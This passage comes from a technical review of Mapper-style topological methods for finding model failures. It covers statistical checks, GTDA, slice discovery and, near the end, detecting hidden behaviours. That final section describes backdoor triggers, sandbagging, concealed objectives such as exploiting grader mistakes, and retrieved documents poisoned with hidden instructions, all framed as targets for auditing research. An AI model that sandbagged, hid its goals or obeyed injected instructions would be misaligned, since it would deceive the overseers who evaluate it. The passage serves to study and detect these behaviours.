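The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. For METABRIC this gives 88 × 0.006 = 0.53, which is far from significant. For TCGA it gives more than 1, which is capped at 1.

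These figures overstate the problem because the tests are correlated. Covers with 24 and 26 intervals cut the same lens into similar slices and often yield nearly the same group. The team also ran a log-rank test only when a graph contained a hotspot. If the 88 covers were equivalent to ten independent tests, the chance of a false positive would be 40% and the corrected METABRIC p-value would be 0.06.

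On the other hand, the 88 covers are for a single lens, and the main text doesn't say how many lenses the team tried. A search that continues until it finds a significant hotspot will eventually find one even in pure noise. If one random lens in ten gives such a hotspot by chance, the search will need ten lenses on average. Four standard lenses (PCA, UMAP, t-SNE and Isomap) produced no hotspot, which the team takes as a sign that searching over random lenses is important. But one would expect the same result if the random lenses succeeded only because there were many of them.

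Loughrey and colleagues reply that the hotspot recurs for several combinations of intervals and overlap, which makes a random artefact less likely. This is good evidence that the group doesn't depend on where one interval happens to end, but it does little to rule out a high relapse rate that arose by chance. If these 39 patients happened to relapse often for unrelated reasons, every cover that isolates them would show the same high rate.

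The second cohort is more convincing because its patients had no influence on the lens. But the team searched the covers again, which made a chance finding more likely. Even if the covers amounted to only ten independent tests, the lowest p-value would be 0.04 or less about a third of the time without any real effect. The team could have avoided this by running a single test. They had already calculated the centre of the METABRIC hotspot, so they could have set a maximum distance from it in METABRIC, then compared the survival of the TCGA patients within that distance with that of the rest.

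### Confirming a group after a search

The same idea works for activations. Searching widely is fine as long as the final test uses data that the search never touched:

1. Before building any graph, split the inputs into an exploration set and a confirmation set. Keep all the vectors from one input together, and near-duplicate inputs too.
2. Search the exploration set freely, and record every layer, lens and cover tried.
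3. Freeze the settings and write down a rule that assigns a new input to the group, such as being within a fixed distance of the group's centre at a particular layer. Any scaling must use averages from the exploration set.
4. Apply the rule to the confirmation set and run one test of the error rate.

Applying a rule is better than building a second graph. A second graph has new nodes, so someone has to search again and decide which one corresponds to the old group.

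The confirmation set must contain enough members of the group. Suppose the model's usual error rate is 5%, the group's is 40%, and one input in 1,000 belongs to the group. A confirmation set of 10,000 inputs then contains about ten members. Three or more errors among those ten would be significant, since this happens only 1.2% of the time at the usual error rate. At the group's error rate, it happens 83% of the time, so the test would probably detect the difference. With five members, two or more errors would be significant, but the test would detect the difference only 66% of the time.

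The group's error rate will usually be lower in the confirmation set, even if the group is real, because the search favours groups whose error rates were high partly by chance in the exploration set. Analysts should therefore plan for a smaller difference than the one they found. If they test several groups, they also need to correct for the number of groups, though correcting for ten is much easier than correcting for thousands of nodes.

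A confirmation set works only once. If the group fails and the analyst adjusts the rule and tries again, the set has become part of the search. It is therefore useful to check first whether the exploration result is surprising at all, by rerunning the whole search on shuffled attributes. The analyst randomly reassigns the errors among the inputs, repeats every step, including the choice of the best lens and cover, and records the best result. After $B$ shuffles, the corrected p-value is

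$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B},$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffles whose best result was at least as strong as the real one. This automatically allows for the correlation between covers, because the shuffled searches use the same covers. The number of lenses has to be fixed in advance, or the shuffled searches must follow the same stopping rule.

If the attribute isn't used as a lens, shuffling it doesn't change the graphs, so the analyst can build them once and recolour them for each shuffle. Yan and colleagues needed about two seconds to build a graph of 27,504 words on a laptop. At that speed, building 1,760 graphs, from 20 lenses with 88 covers each, would take about an hour.

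Published Mapper studies rarely include such checks. Topaz surveyed 13 analyses from ten studies and found that only one, by Lum and colleagues, compared the graph's structure with what random data would produce.

The real graph will score higher than nearly every shuffle of the errors even if errors depend on position in the graph only because of something simple, such as input length. Shuffling errors only among inputs of similar length and the same class rules out this explanation. Topaz's objection to shuffling group labels doesn't apply to shuffling errors, because the errors weren't used to build the graph.

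### Asking a language model what a group means

A list of suspect inputs is more useful if someone can describe what they share. *Explainable Mapper* automates this description for graphs of word vectors. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, in two roles. Yan and colleagues call these roles agents, although each only follows fixed prompts.

The explanation agent receives the sentences from a node, with the relevant word in brackets. It describes how the bracketed words are used in 50 words or fewer and adds three keywords. It can also describe an edge, a path or a component, or compare two of them.

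The verification agent then tests whether the description is stable:

1. It writes five variants of each sentence, either rephrasing it or changing one word, but always keeping the bracketed word.
2. The system computes the word's vector in each variant. It keeps a variant for each sentence only if its average distance to the node's original vectors is below the average distance between those vectors.
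3. The agent describes the new sentences using the same prompt as before.
4. A small language model turns both descriptions into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the consistency score.

A high score means that slightly different sentences lead to a similar description. Yan and colleagues stress that this shows robustness, not correctness. A vague description such as "words used in an economic context" will stay much the same after almost any small edit to the sentences. The second step also removes the variants that leave the node, although these could be the most informative. If a node supposedly groups words by the topic of money, the natural test is to change the topic and see whether the vectors leave the node.

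The system's trajectories come closer to such a test. GPT-4o turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from another through a series of small edits, and the system marks where each intermediate sentence falls in the graph. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Yan and colleagues used this on two nodes for the word "until". The agent had suggested that one node was about precise times, but two intermediate sentences with precise times fell in the other node. The team rejected the explanation and suggested that the position of "until" in the sentence mattered instead.

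The 2026 revision includes another trajectory for "until", apparently between the same two components. This time the switch coincided with the words "have to", but it moved to a different edit when the team added more intermediate sentences. A single chain of edits changes several things along the way, so it can rule out an explanation more easily than establish one. One could test whether position matters by moving "until" in a hundred sentences without changing the words.

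The first version only replicated earlier findings on a fine-tuned BERT. The revision covers five models and two datasets and adds a study with six experts in language or machine learning, none of whom had used Mapper before. Each had a 90-minute session. The experts confirmed the agent's explanation in 19 of 26 cases, rejected it in three and were undecided in two. No judgement was recorded for the other two.

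Experts can confirm an explanation that is wrong, and the case-by-case results give some reason for caution. The experts confirmed the agent's explanation in four of the seven cases where they already had a specific idea of their own, and in 15 of the 19 where they had only a general idea or none. The numbers are too small to be sure, but people may accept a plausible description more readily when they have nothing to compare it with.

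One of the rejected explanations had a consistency score of 0.92. It compared two components containing the word "resources" and described one as about "abundance or lack" and the other as about "scarcity". The expert could not tell these descriptions apart. He had thought the components separated island countries from others, but when he reread the sentences, he found island countries in both.

None of these cases included a test of whether the explanations help to find errors. The nearest example is a path in which uses of "to" shift from the category Goal to Organization. The explanation for this path mentioned educational settings and scored 0.86. Yan and colleagues suggest adding training examples of that kind, but they don't report the model's accuracy on such sentences. Testing the model on new sentences with "to" in educational and other settings would show whether it does worse on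 the educational ones.

The team leaves language models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT and Llama, for future work. In those models, editing the words after the bracketed one wouldn't change its vector, so such a variant would always stay in the node. The verification agent would have to edit only the earlier words or use a later token's vector.

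## Whether the graphs can reveal rare failures

Imagenette is a set of photographs of ten easily recognised things, such as churches, golf balls and cassette players. Seven of its 12,894 training images, about one in 1,800, are labelled "cassette player" but show cars. Liu, Dey and Gleich found them by browsing a graph built with GTDA (graph-based topological data analysis), a method related to Mapper that they present in *Topological structure of complex predictions*. This is the most direct evidence that such a graph can help someone find a very rare fault.

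### How GTDA builds its graph

GTDA uses a classifier's output probabilities as lenses, one for each class. Ordinary Mapper would need far too many boxes to handle that many lenses. Liu and colleagues considered using PCA to combine the lenses, but the new lenses would no longer correspond to classes. They also tried density-based and multiscale versions of Mapper, without success.

Their own method starts from a graph in which the data points themselves are the nodes. For images, they link each image to the five others whose late-layer activations are most similar by cosine similarity. GTDA then takes these steps:

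1. Smooth the lenses. With the usual settings, each point keeps half of its own probabilities and takes the other half from the average of its neighbours. The algorithm repeats this five or ten times, then stretches each lens to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take a connected set of points and find the lens whose values range most widely within it.
3. Cut that range in the middle, and extend the lower half slightly (usually by 1%) so that the halves overlap.
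4. Split each half into connected pieces, using the links between points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on every piece until it has at most K points or its lens values barely differ.
6. Merge any piece of five points or fewer into the linked piece with the most similar predictions. The resulting pieces are the nodes.
7. Draw an edge between any two nodes that share a point. Then add extra edges to join components of five nodes or fewer to a neighbouring component.

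If the "gas pump" probability in a set runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and no other probability varies as much, GTDA first cuts the set at 0.5. It may then split the two halves on different lenses. GTDA needs no clustering radius because the links already determine which points belong together.

Some of these steps can hide small groups. Smoothing pulls an input's predictions towards those of its neighbours, and step 6 merges any group of five or fewer into a larger one. GTDA can also leave out groups that are too well separated. In a study of 23,376 gene variants, 338 were missing from the final graph because they were in small pieces of the neighbour graph with no links to the rest. Ten nearly identical failures could form such a piece if each had its five nearest neighbours among the other nine. Anyone using GTDA to look for rare failures should therefore list the inputs it leaves out, as with the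 noise points in ordinary Mapper.

### Estimating errors from nearby labels

GTDA also estimates which predictions are wrong, without using the correct labels for those inputs. It spreads the known labels of the training data over the graph and checks whether the labels that reach an input agree with the model's prediction.

The spreading uses the original links between points, but only those whose two ends share a node, plus the links added in step 7. Each point has one score per class. At the start, a training point scores 1 for its known class, and all other scores are 0. If $\hat P^{(i)}$ is the table of scores after $i$ rounds, the next round gives

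$$\hat P^{(i+1)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat P^{(0)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D^{-1}A\,\hat P^{(i)},$$

where $D^{-1}A$ replaces each point's scores with the average of its neighbours' scores. After 10 or 20 rounds, the algorithm rescales each point's scores to add up to 1. The estimated error is 1 minus the score of the class that the model predicted.

Suppose an unlabelled image has three neighbours, all training images with no other links. Two are labelled "gas pump" and one "cassette player", so the image's scores are 2/3 for "gas pump" and 1/3 for "cassette player". The estimated error is 0.67 if the model predicted "cassette player" and 0.33 if it predicted "gas pump".

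Liu and colleagues first tested GTDA's error estimates on a toy problem with 1,000 points on a rolled-up sheet, divided into three classes along its length. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher estimated error than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUC was 0.95 for GTDA and 0.87 for the model's uncertainty (1 minus the probability of its prediction).

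The toy problem suits the method because nearby points on the sheet nearly always have the same class. The gap was larger for a model that predicted which BRCA1 gene variants are harmful, with an AUC of 0.90 for GTDA and 0.66 for uncertainty. Reversing the predictions that GTDA flagged as likely errors raised test accuracy from 78% to 86%.

However, the model being corrected was a logistic regression, which can only divide the variants with a flat boundary. GTDA was given the labels of half the variants and could use those of nearby variants to make its predictions. The improvement may therefore show only that predicting from neighbours' labels suits these data better than a flat boundary. The paper acknowledges that other methods "can also give similar error estimations" and argues that GTDA's advantage is a map that people can inspect. Spreading the same labels over the complete neighbour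 graph, without dividing it into nodes, would show how much the nodes contribute to the AUC.

### Seven cars and a gas pump

The image classifier was ResNet50, which Liu and colleagues adapted to Imagenette by retraining only its last layer. The seven cars were in the part of the graph where the model mostly predicted "gas pump", presumably because gas pumps and cars often appear in the same photographs. The team suspects the wrong labels came from car advertisements that mentioned a cassette player.

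A list of the model's errors would probably have missed this group. The team retrained the last layer 100 times, and on average only 1.3 of the seven images counted as errors, because the model usually agreed with the wrong label. Still, in 74 of the 100 graphs, all seven were in one component, close to each other and next to images of another class. In the other 26, four to six were.

This stability is less impressive than it sounds. The links between images came from activations in layers that the retraining left unchanged, so the neighbour graph should have been nearly identical all 100 times. Only the lenses varied. Retraining the whole network would be a harder test.

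The team also drew 10,000 random sets of seven images from the components of one graph, and none met the same criteria. Random images are rarely grouped together, so this mainly confirms that the seven cars resemble one another. A more useful test would count the other tight groups that met the criteria but had nothing wrong with them, because a person browsing the graph has to look through those too.

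For comparison, the team ran ordinary Mapper on the same images with ten lenses. The graph had one large component per class and no sign of the cars, and about 28% of the images were in tiny components or discarded as noise. But the settings seem to have put Mapper at a disadvantage. According to the paper, the activation vectors had length 1 and DBSCAN's radius was 3. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so DBSCAN could not have separated any of the images within a box.

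A fairer comparison was with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. Both methods picked out confusing "cassette player" images, but influence functions took almost four hours and GTDA took about one minute.

### Wrong labels on chest X-rays

The X-ray study is larger and has a better check. Its dataset has 112,120 chest X-rays, with labels that a text-mining program extracted from radiologists' reports. Experienced radiologists had relabelled 810 of the test images, and 222 of the original labels were wrong about whether the patient was healthy.

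GTDA flagged 265 of the 810 labels as suspicious, and 138 of those were wrong. Picking 265 at random would have found about 73 wrong labels. GTDA's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a method that uses only the model's confidence.

The rule flags an image when GTDA's estimate disagrees strongly with the image's own label. With two classes, the model's prediction almost cancels out of this rule, which then flags an image when most of the label weight reaching it is for the other class. The model still shapes the graph, but the natural method to compare it with is a simple vote among the nearest labelled X-rays.

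Wrong labels were also common in this test, at 27% of the images. The component with the most wrong labels had 18, and 14 of GTDA's 17 flags there were correct. GTDA also raised 33 false flags in components that had no wrong labels. These false flags matter for rare faults, because most parts of the graph would then contain no fault.

### Scale and sensitivity to settings

GTDA can process far more data than most Mapper studies have used. Liu and colleagues analysed 1.3 million ImageNet images in 7.24 hours on a 128-core server, using 2,000 lenses taken from two classifiers with 1,000 classes each. They wanted to find where ResNet50 outperforms AlexNet, an older network. For example, AlexNet often failed to recognise a screwdriver when only its tip or a small part of its handle was visible.

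That graph had 63,239 nodes in 3,395 components. Spending one minute on each would take about 57 hours, so someone looking for an unknown failure would need a way to rank the components. The screwdriver example was easier to find because the team was looking at one named class.

The method has eight settings, and the paper's section on sensitivity concentrates on K, the size at which splitting stops, and the overlap. In a graph of 39,747 Amazon products, confusions between routers and other networking products, and between data storage and computer components, appeared with K at both 100 and 200 and with overlaps from 0.5% to 1.5%. With a much larger K, classes merged and small ones lost their structure.

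These confusions involve categories with more than a thousand products each, so their stability is little evidence that a group of ten or fifty would be stable too. The team also chose the settings by eye. They recommend lowering the overlap until every component is small enough to draw clearly, but a small group can still be hidden in a graph that is easy to draw.

### Using the error as a lens

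One study has tested ordinary Mapper directly on a network's failures. In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.05% accuracy, then flipped a random 25% of the pixels in each test image, which reduced accuracy to about 40%. They built Mapper graphs from 16,000 clean and noisy images at a time, using the network's activations for clustering. Their four lenses were the first principal component, the true digit, and the probabilities the network gave to the true digit and to its own answer.

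They kept groups of at least 15 images in which the network did worse than on clean data, giving about 40 groups per graph. The groups' high error rates prove nothing, because error was one of the lenses used to build the graphs. The useful test was to train a simple classifier to recognise each group and, when a new image seemed to belong to one, replace the network's answer with that group's true digit. This raised accuracy on newly corrupted images from 41% to 60%.

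So the groups captured repeated mistakes that a simple rule could correct. But the new images were the same digits with fresh noise, and the classifiers had already seen most of those digits. The failures were also far from rare, since the network misread more than half of the noisy images.

### The smallest group a graph can show

Suppose a failure affects 0.05% of inputs, about the same share as the cars in Imagenette. A set of 100,000 inputs then contains 50 cases, and a random sample of 10,000 contains five on average. GTDA merges groups of five or fewer into other groups, so the sample needs at least six cases for the failure to form its own group. The chance of that is about 38%.

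The table shows how large a random sample must be to have a 95% chance of containing enough cases. It uses the minimum group sizes from studies discussed in this and earlier sections.

| Method | Fewest cases it can show as a group | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN, as Rair and colleagues set it | 2 | 9,500 |
| DBSCAN, as Rathore and colleagues set it for InceptionV1 | 5 | 18,300 |
| GTDA with its usual settings | 6 | 21,000 |
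| Failure groups of Carlsson and colleagues | 15 | 43,800 |
| Hotspots of Loughrey and colleagues | 30 | 79,100 |

These are best cases, because they assume that the whole group lands in one slice. If the slices divide the group into two equal parts, DBSCAN needs about 26,000 inputs for a 95% chance that at least one part has five members. With a minimum as low as HDBSCAN's two, the group may appear, but so will a great many meaningless pairs.

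An analyst who knows which predictions are wrong can draw a much better sample than a random one. If the model gets 5% of 100,000 inputs wrong, the analyst can keep all 5,000 errors and add 5,000 correct predictions for contrast. If the model fails on all 50 rare cases, this sample of 10,000 contains all of them, while a random sample of the same size would contain about five. The error rates in the nodes will be too high, but the analyst can correct them using the known sampling rates.

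Fifty cases still won't stand out in the graph if their activations in the chosen layer resemble those of ordinary inputs. The cars probably stood out because ResNet50 had learned to recognise cars while training on the full ImageNet dataset, before the team adapted it. If a network has never learned to distinguish a group, that group's activations may be scattered among those of ordinary inputs.

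There is good evidence that a classifier's own activations can be worse than another model's for finding its failures. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of vectors for finding groups with high error rates. On natural images, the classifier's last-layer activations did almost 15 percentage points worse than vectors from two general-purpose image models. The gap was much smaller when the classifier was relying on a misleading clue, such as the sky in photographs of birds, which makes sense because a network has to represent a clue to use it. For other failures, another model's vectors may be a better basis for the graph. The study did not test middle layers, which might do better than the last one.

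### Simpler tools when the errors are known

Domino is a slice discovery method. A "slice" here is a group of inputs that have something in common and on which the model does badly, and is unrelated to Mapper's intervals. Slice discovery methods have the same goal as a search for error hotspots, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly.

Domino fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the vectors, the true labels and the model's predictions together, so the members of a cluster tend to be similar and to share a kind of mistake. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 problems in which they had planted or identified a group beforehand. Domino found 36% of the groups, and no earlier method found more than 23%.

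The Spotlight method looks for the single region of activation space where a model's average loss (a measure of how wrong each prediction is) is highest. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) applied it to a model that judges whether Amazon reviews are positive. It found a region of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently called negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled. Sorting by loss would therefore have ranked the Spanish reviews below the mislabelled ones, so grouping by activations clearly helped here.

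*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods, including the paper's own (MCSD), on 886 image problems. The figures below are the percentage of each method's ten top-ranked images that belonged to the known group.

| Method | Misleading clue | Rare subclass | Mislabelled subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
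| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

Rankings like this depend on who designs the test. PlaneSpot comes last here, but Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), who invented it, found in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that it matched or beat existing methods in many of their own experiments.

Even the "rare" groups in this benchmark are 10 to 100 times as common as the failure in the example above. They make up 1% to 10% of a class, which is 0.5% to 5% of all inputs with two equal classes. Spotlight would have particular trouble with the failure in the example. D'Eon and colleagues tried regions containing as little as 0.1% of the data, but they saw no common theme in the smallest ones and settled on 2% for images. In a set of 100,000 images, a region of that size has about 2,000, so the 50 failures would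 make up at most 2.5% of it.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested plain k-means clustering on four image datasets, and it did badly. For ordinary networks, between 5% and 20% of the top ten images from k-means belonged to the right group, compared with 44% to 75% for Domino. But they allowed k-means at most 20 clusters, so the average cluster held at least 5% of the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods such as HDBSCAN, which can find hundreds of small clusters.

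Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100%, but it works only on networks that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then use these to choose a class. They think part of its advantage comes from clustering only the errors, which anyone with labels can do. In the earlier example, this would raise the 50 failures from 0.05% of the inputs being clustered to 1%.

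An even simpler method is to group the inputs by true label and predicted label, as in a confusion matrix. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, this beat Domino's clustering when the errors came from a spurious correlation. Researchers who find a group of errors with Mapper should at least show that a confusion matrix would have missed it.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover image classification and simplified misleading clues. For language models, one can search combinations of named properties instead. In an example from *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a tool called SliceLine searched a set of questions about long documents and found a group with a 93% error rate. The documents in this group were relatively short and shared many words with the questions, but contained few names. The paper treats such results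 only as candidates, and they would need to be confirmed on held-out data, as Mapper hotspots would. SliceLine also can't find a group unless someone has already thought of the properties that define it.

### What the edges add to plain clustering

None of these comparisons includes Mapper. In 2026, Sen and colleagues compared several versions of Mapper with each other on stability, cluster quality and preservation of shape, and no version was best at all three. They used synthetic data and handwritten digits, and did not test whether the graphs reveal failures.

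MCSD offers some indirect evidence that links between inputs help. It connects each input to its nearest neighbours and gives input $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij},$$

where $l_i$ is the loss on input $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The total weight has an upper limit, which keeps the group small. The first sum favours inputs that the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours inputs that are neighbours of one another. Six errors that are each other's five nearest neighbours add 30λ to the score, while six scattered errors add nothing.

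If λ is zero, the links have no effect and the method picks the inputs with the highest losses. In Yu and colleagues' example of a blond-hair classifier, the blond people with the highest losses had no obvious common feature, whereas all the example images from MCSD's group were of men. In a set of online comments, MCSD found a group of toxic comments that a BERT model classified correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 61% for toxic comments overall. Most comments in the group expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups.

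These links connect individual inputs, while Mapper's edges connect clusters that share inputs. Mapper's edges are most useful for rejoining a group that the intervals have split, but this is not an advantage over plain clustering, which doesn't split the group. The edges do add information when a group blends gradually into ordinary data. One can follow a flare inwards from the failures and see which property changes as the errors stop. A list of separate clusters doesn't show that order.

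Liu and colleagues come closest to a measurement. For each gene variant, they counted how many of the other variants within three links were in the same coding section of the gene. GTDA's graph did better than the neighbour graph it started from, so dividing the data into nodes had removed some misleading links. It also did better than ordinary Mapper, t-SNE and UMAP. However, a variant with fewer than five others within three links scored zero, which penalised Mapper for its many tiny components.

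The 886 problems used by Yu and colleagues would make a good test. One could compare how well failures are isolated by HDBSCAN run on all the vectors at once, by the single Mapper nodes with the highest error rates, and by groups of Mapper nodes joined by edges. Slicing helps if the single nodes do better than HDBSCAN, and the edges also help if the joined nodes do better than the single ones.

### Failures that nobody has scored

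Domino, Spotlight and MCSD need the right label for every input they search, and so does colouring a Mapper graph by error. When a language model writes long answers, there may be no such label, and the failures nobody has thought to score are often the ones an analyst most wants to find.

GTDA relaxes this requirement, since its error estimate needs labels only for the training data. But it can't help find a failure in a region that has no labelled points nearby, or where the labels are wrong in the same way as the predictions. On the gene variants, 2,031 of its estimates were off by more than 0.5. The method also assumes a fixed list of classes, so an open-ended answer would first need a grade, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate".

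Without labels, one can still rank inputs by how far they are from their neighbours. The distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour would miss a tight group of 50, because each member has 49 others close by. The 60th-nearest neighbour has to lie outside the group, so the distance to it will be large if the group is well separated. This ranking takes one line of code and no lens, and a Mapper graph should be able to find something that the ranking misses.

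A group of prompts may have a strange position in the graph, or form a separate component, even though the model handles them perfectly. They may just be in Portuguese, for example. Someone has to read the outputs to find out whether the model is failing, and can use the graph to choose which ones to read. Suppose there are 100,000 outputs, 50 of them bad, and enough time to read 5,000. A random selection would include two or three of the bad ones, which could easily look like unrelated accidents. If the graph has 500 nodes and the 50 bad outputs make up one of them, reading ten from each node would turn up ten bad outputs in the same node. Ordinary clustering would work just as well if it also put the bad outputs together and someone read ten from each cluster. Neither approach would catch a backdoor if none of the 100,000 inputs contained its trigger.

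## Whether the graphs can reveal hidden behaviours

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a street-sign classifier. The attacker adds training photographs of stop signs with a small sticker on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. The classifier still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes normal tests, but it mistakes a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign.

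A model can also hide its abilities or its goals. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than the model could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A concealed objective is a goal that the model acts on but denies when asked, such as getting high scores by exploiting a grader's mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published a Mapper graph of a model with a known hidden behaviour. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) is the closest in subject, as it covers backdoored ("trojaned") networks, but its detector is not Mapper. The evidence on whether Mapper could reveal a hidden behaviour therefore comes from other methods.

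Mapper could reveal a hidden behaviour only under these conditions:

1. The collected inputs include some that set the behaviour off.
2. The activations of those inputs differ from the rest enough for clustering to separate them.
3. An analyst can recognise the group without an attribute to colour by. Hotspot methods need an attribute, and nobody has measured one for a behaviour they don't know about.

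### Getting the trigger into the sample

Chen and colleagues looked for backdoors in the training data, which has to include inputs with the trigger for the attack to work. But someone auditing a finished model usually has to collect inputs from elsewhere.

Some triggers will turn up in ordinary conversations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation when the user asks about specific legislation, and a large sample of real chats would probably include a few such questions. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, which far fewer chats would trigger. If the trigger is a password of eight random letters, it will practically never appear by chance, because there are about 209 billion possibilities.

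A sample can also miss a behaviour because its conversations are too short. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied apparent distress in Gemma3-27b-it, which the model expresses without a planted trigger but only after several exchanges with the user. A graph of single prompts would not include this behaviour.

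The model can sometimes supply the missing inputs. When Sheshadri and colleagues had their models write the user's side of the conversation, the models biased towards Anthropic researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. An automated investigator with this tool identified the bias in 29 of 32 runs on two models, but it rarely did so by chatting alone. One could add such generated prompts to a Mapper sample, but in this case reading them was enough to reveal the bias.

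Sandbagging causes a different sampling problem. Researchers often imitate it by password-locking a model, which means training it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary test questions don't contain the password, so they all trigger the behaviour, and the sample has plenty of sandbagged answers but no normal ones to compare them with.

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built one model, Oak, that underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges. A Mapper graph of Oak's activations would probably separate those challenges from the other tasks, but so would a graph of an honest model's activations, because the texts are so different.

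### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Chen and colleagues expected backdoored inputs to have unusual activations because the network classifies them using different features. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign correctly by detecting the features of speed-limit signs, but it gives the doctored stop sign the same label by detecting the features of a stop sign plus the sticker.

Activation clustering trains the network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations. It then takes one class at a time, reduces the dimensionality of its activations, and divides them into two clusters with k-means. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned inputs landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones over 99% of the time.

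This is close to a Mapper graph with the class as the lens, no overlap and two clusters per slice, so it is the best evidence that a Mapper-like procedure can isolate a backdoor.

But k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to decide which clusters were suspicious. One rule flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half. Another flags a class whose silhouette score is above a threshold of about 0.10 to 0.15. The slowest method retrains the network without the cluster and checks whether the new network gives the removed inputs a different label.

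Dividing each class in two is a poor way to find rare triggers. Suppose a class forms a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation σ in its widest direction, and a share p of its members form a tight group at distance D from the rest. Splitting off the group reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by p(1 − p)D². Cutting the main cloud in half reduces it by (2/π)σ². K-means therefore prefers to isolate the group only if, roughly,

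$$D > \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The group must be at least 2.7σ away if it makes up 10% of the class, 8σ at 1%, and 80σ at 0.01%. Density-based clustering, which most Mapper studies of activations use, has no such limit, but it needs a minimum number of points.

Tran, Li and Madry introduced another method, spectral signatures, in the same year. For each class, it finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most and gives each input the score

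$$s(x) = \big((a(x) - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $a(x)$ is the input's activation vector and $\bar a$ is the class average. It then removes the inputs with the highest scores and retrains the network. The score is the square of the first principal component, so a Mapper graph of one class with that lens would put high-scoring inputs at its ends. This method also has trouble with rare triggers, because a very small group has little influence on the direction of greatest variance.

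Later attacks weakened the assumption that poisoned activations can be separated from clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the two do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. The survey also covers attacks that leave every label correct. One defence against these uses each training input's nearest neighbours in activation space, much as GTDA does to estimate errors.

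Some backdoors exist in networks that nobody has poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers for such backdoors. The silhouette scores of clean sets and of sets containing triggered images overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher. This may be because these triggers use features the network already associates with the target class, which would place the triggered images among the class's ordinary members. If so, a Mapper graph of the same layer would not separate them either.

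### Clean and manipulated prompts in six language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) uses persistent homology, a topological method other than Mapper, to look for the effects of manipulation. Persistent homology links all points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance and records when separate pieces merge and when loops appear and fill in. Features that last over a wide range of distances are more likely to reflect the shape of the data than noise.

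Their main data came from about 62,000 inputs, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. In the poisoned inputs, the document contained hidden instructions for a different task. The team recorded the last token's activations in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they studied, they drew 64 random samples of 4,096 clean inputs and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones. They summarized each sample with 41 numbers, dropped the redundant ones, and trained a simple classifier to tell clean samples from poisoned ones.

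The classifier was 100% accurate on test samples for all six models. The poisoned samples were generally more spread out and, in most models, had fewer loops. But the team knew which inputs were poisoned and sampled the two kinds separately, so every sample was entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Someone looking for an unknown trigger would have a mixture of clean and poisoned inputs. If one input in 1,000 were poisoned, a sample of 4,096 would contain about four, and the team did not test whether four would noticeably change the summary numbers.

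Telling samples of 4,096 inputs apart is also much easier than telling single inputs apart. Suppose clean and poisoned inputs differ on average by a tenth of a standard deviation in some quantity. Sorting single inputs by that quantity would be right only 52% of the time. The average over 4,096 independent inputs has a standard error of 1/64 of a standard deviation, so sorting samples by their averages would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The test was also not fully independent, because the training and test samples must have shared many inputs. The 64 samples of each kind needed 262,144 draws, over four times the size of the collection.

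The paper's simpler baseline is more informative about Mapper. A linear classifier trained on single activation vectors from Mistral 7B correctly classified 99.5% of inputs at layer 1 and 100% at the four later layers reported. Manipulated prompts therefore have different activations from clean ones, at least when the manipulation adds a whole new task to the text.

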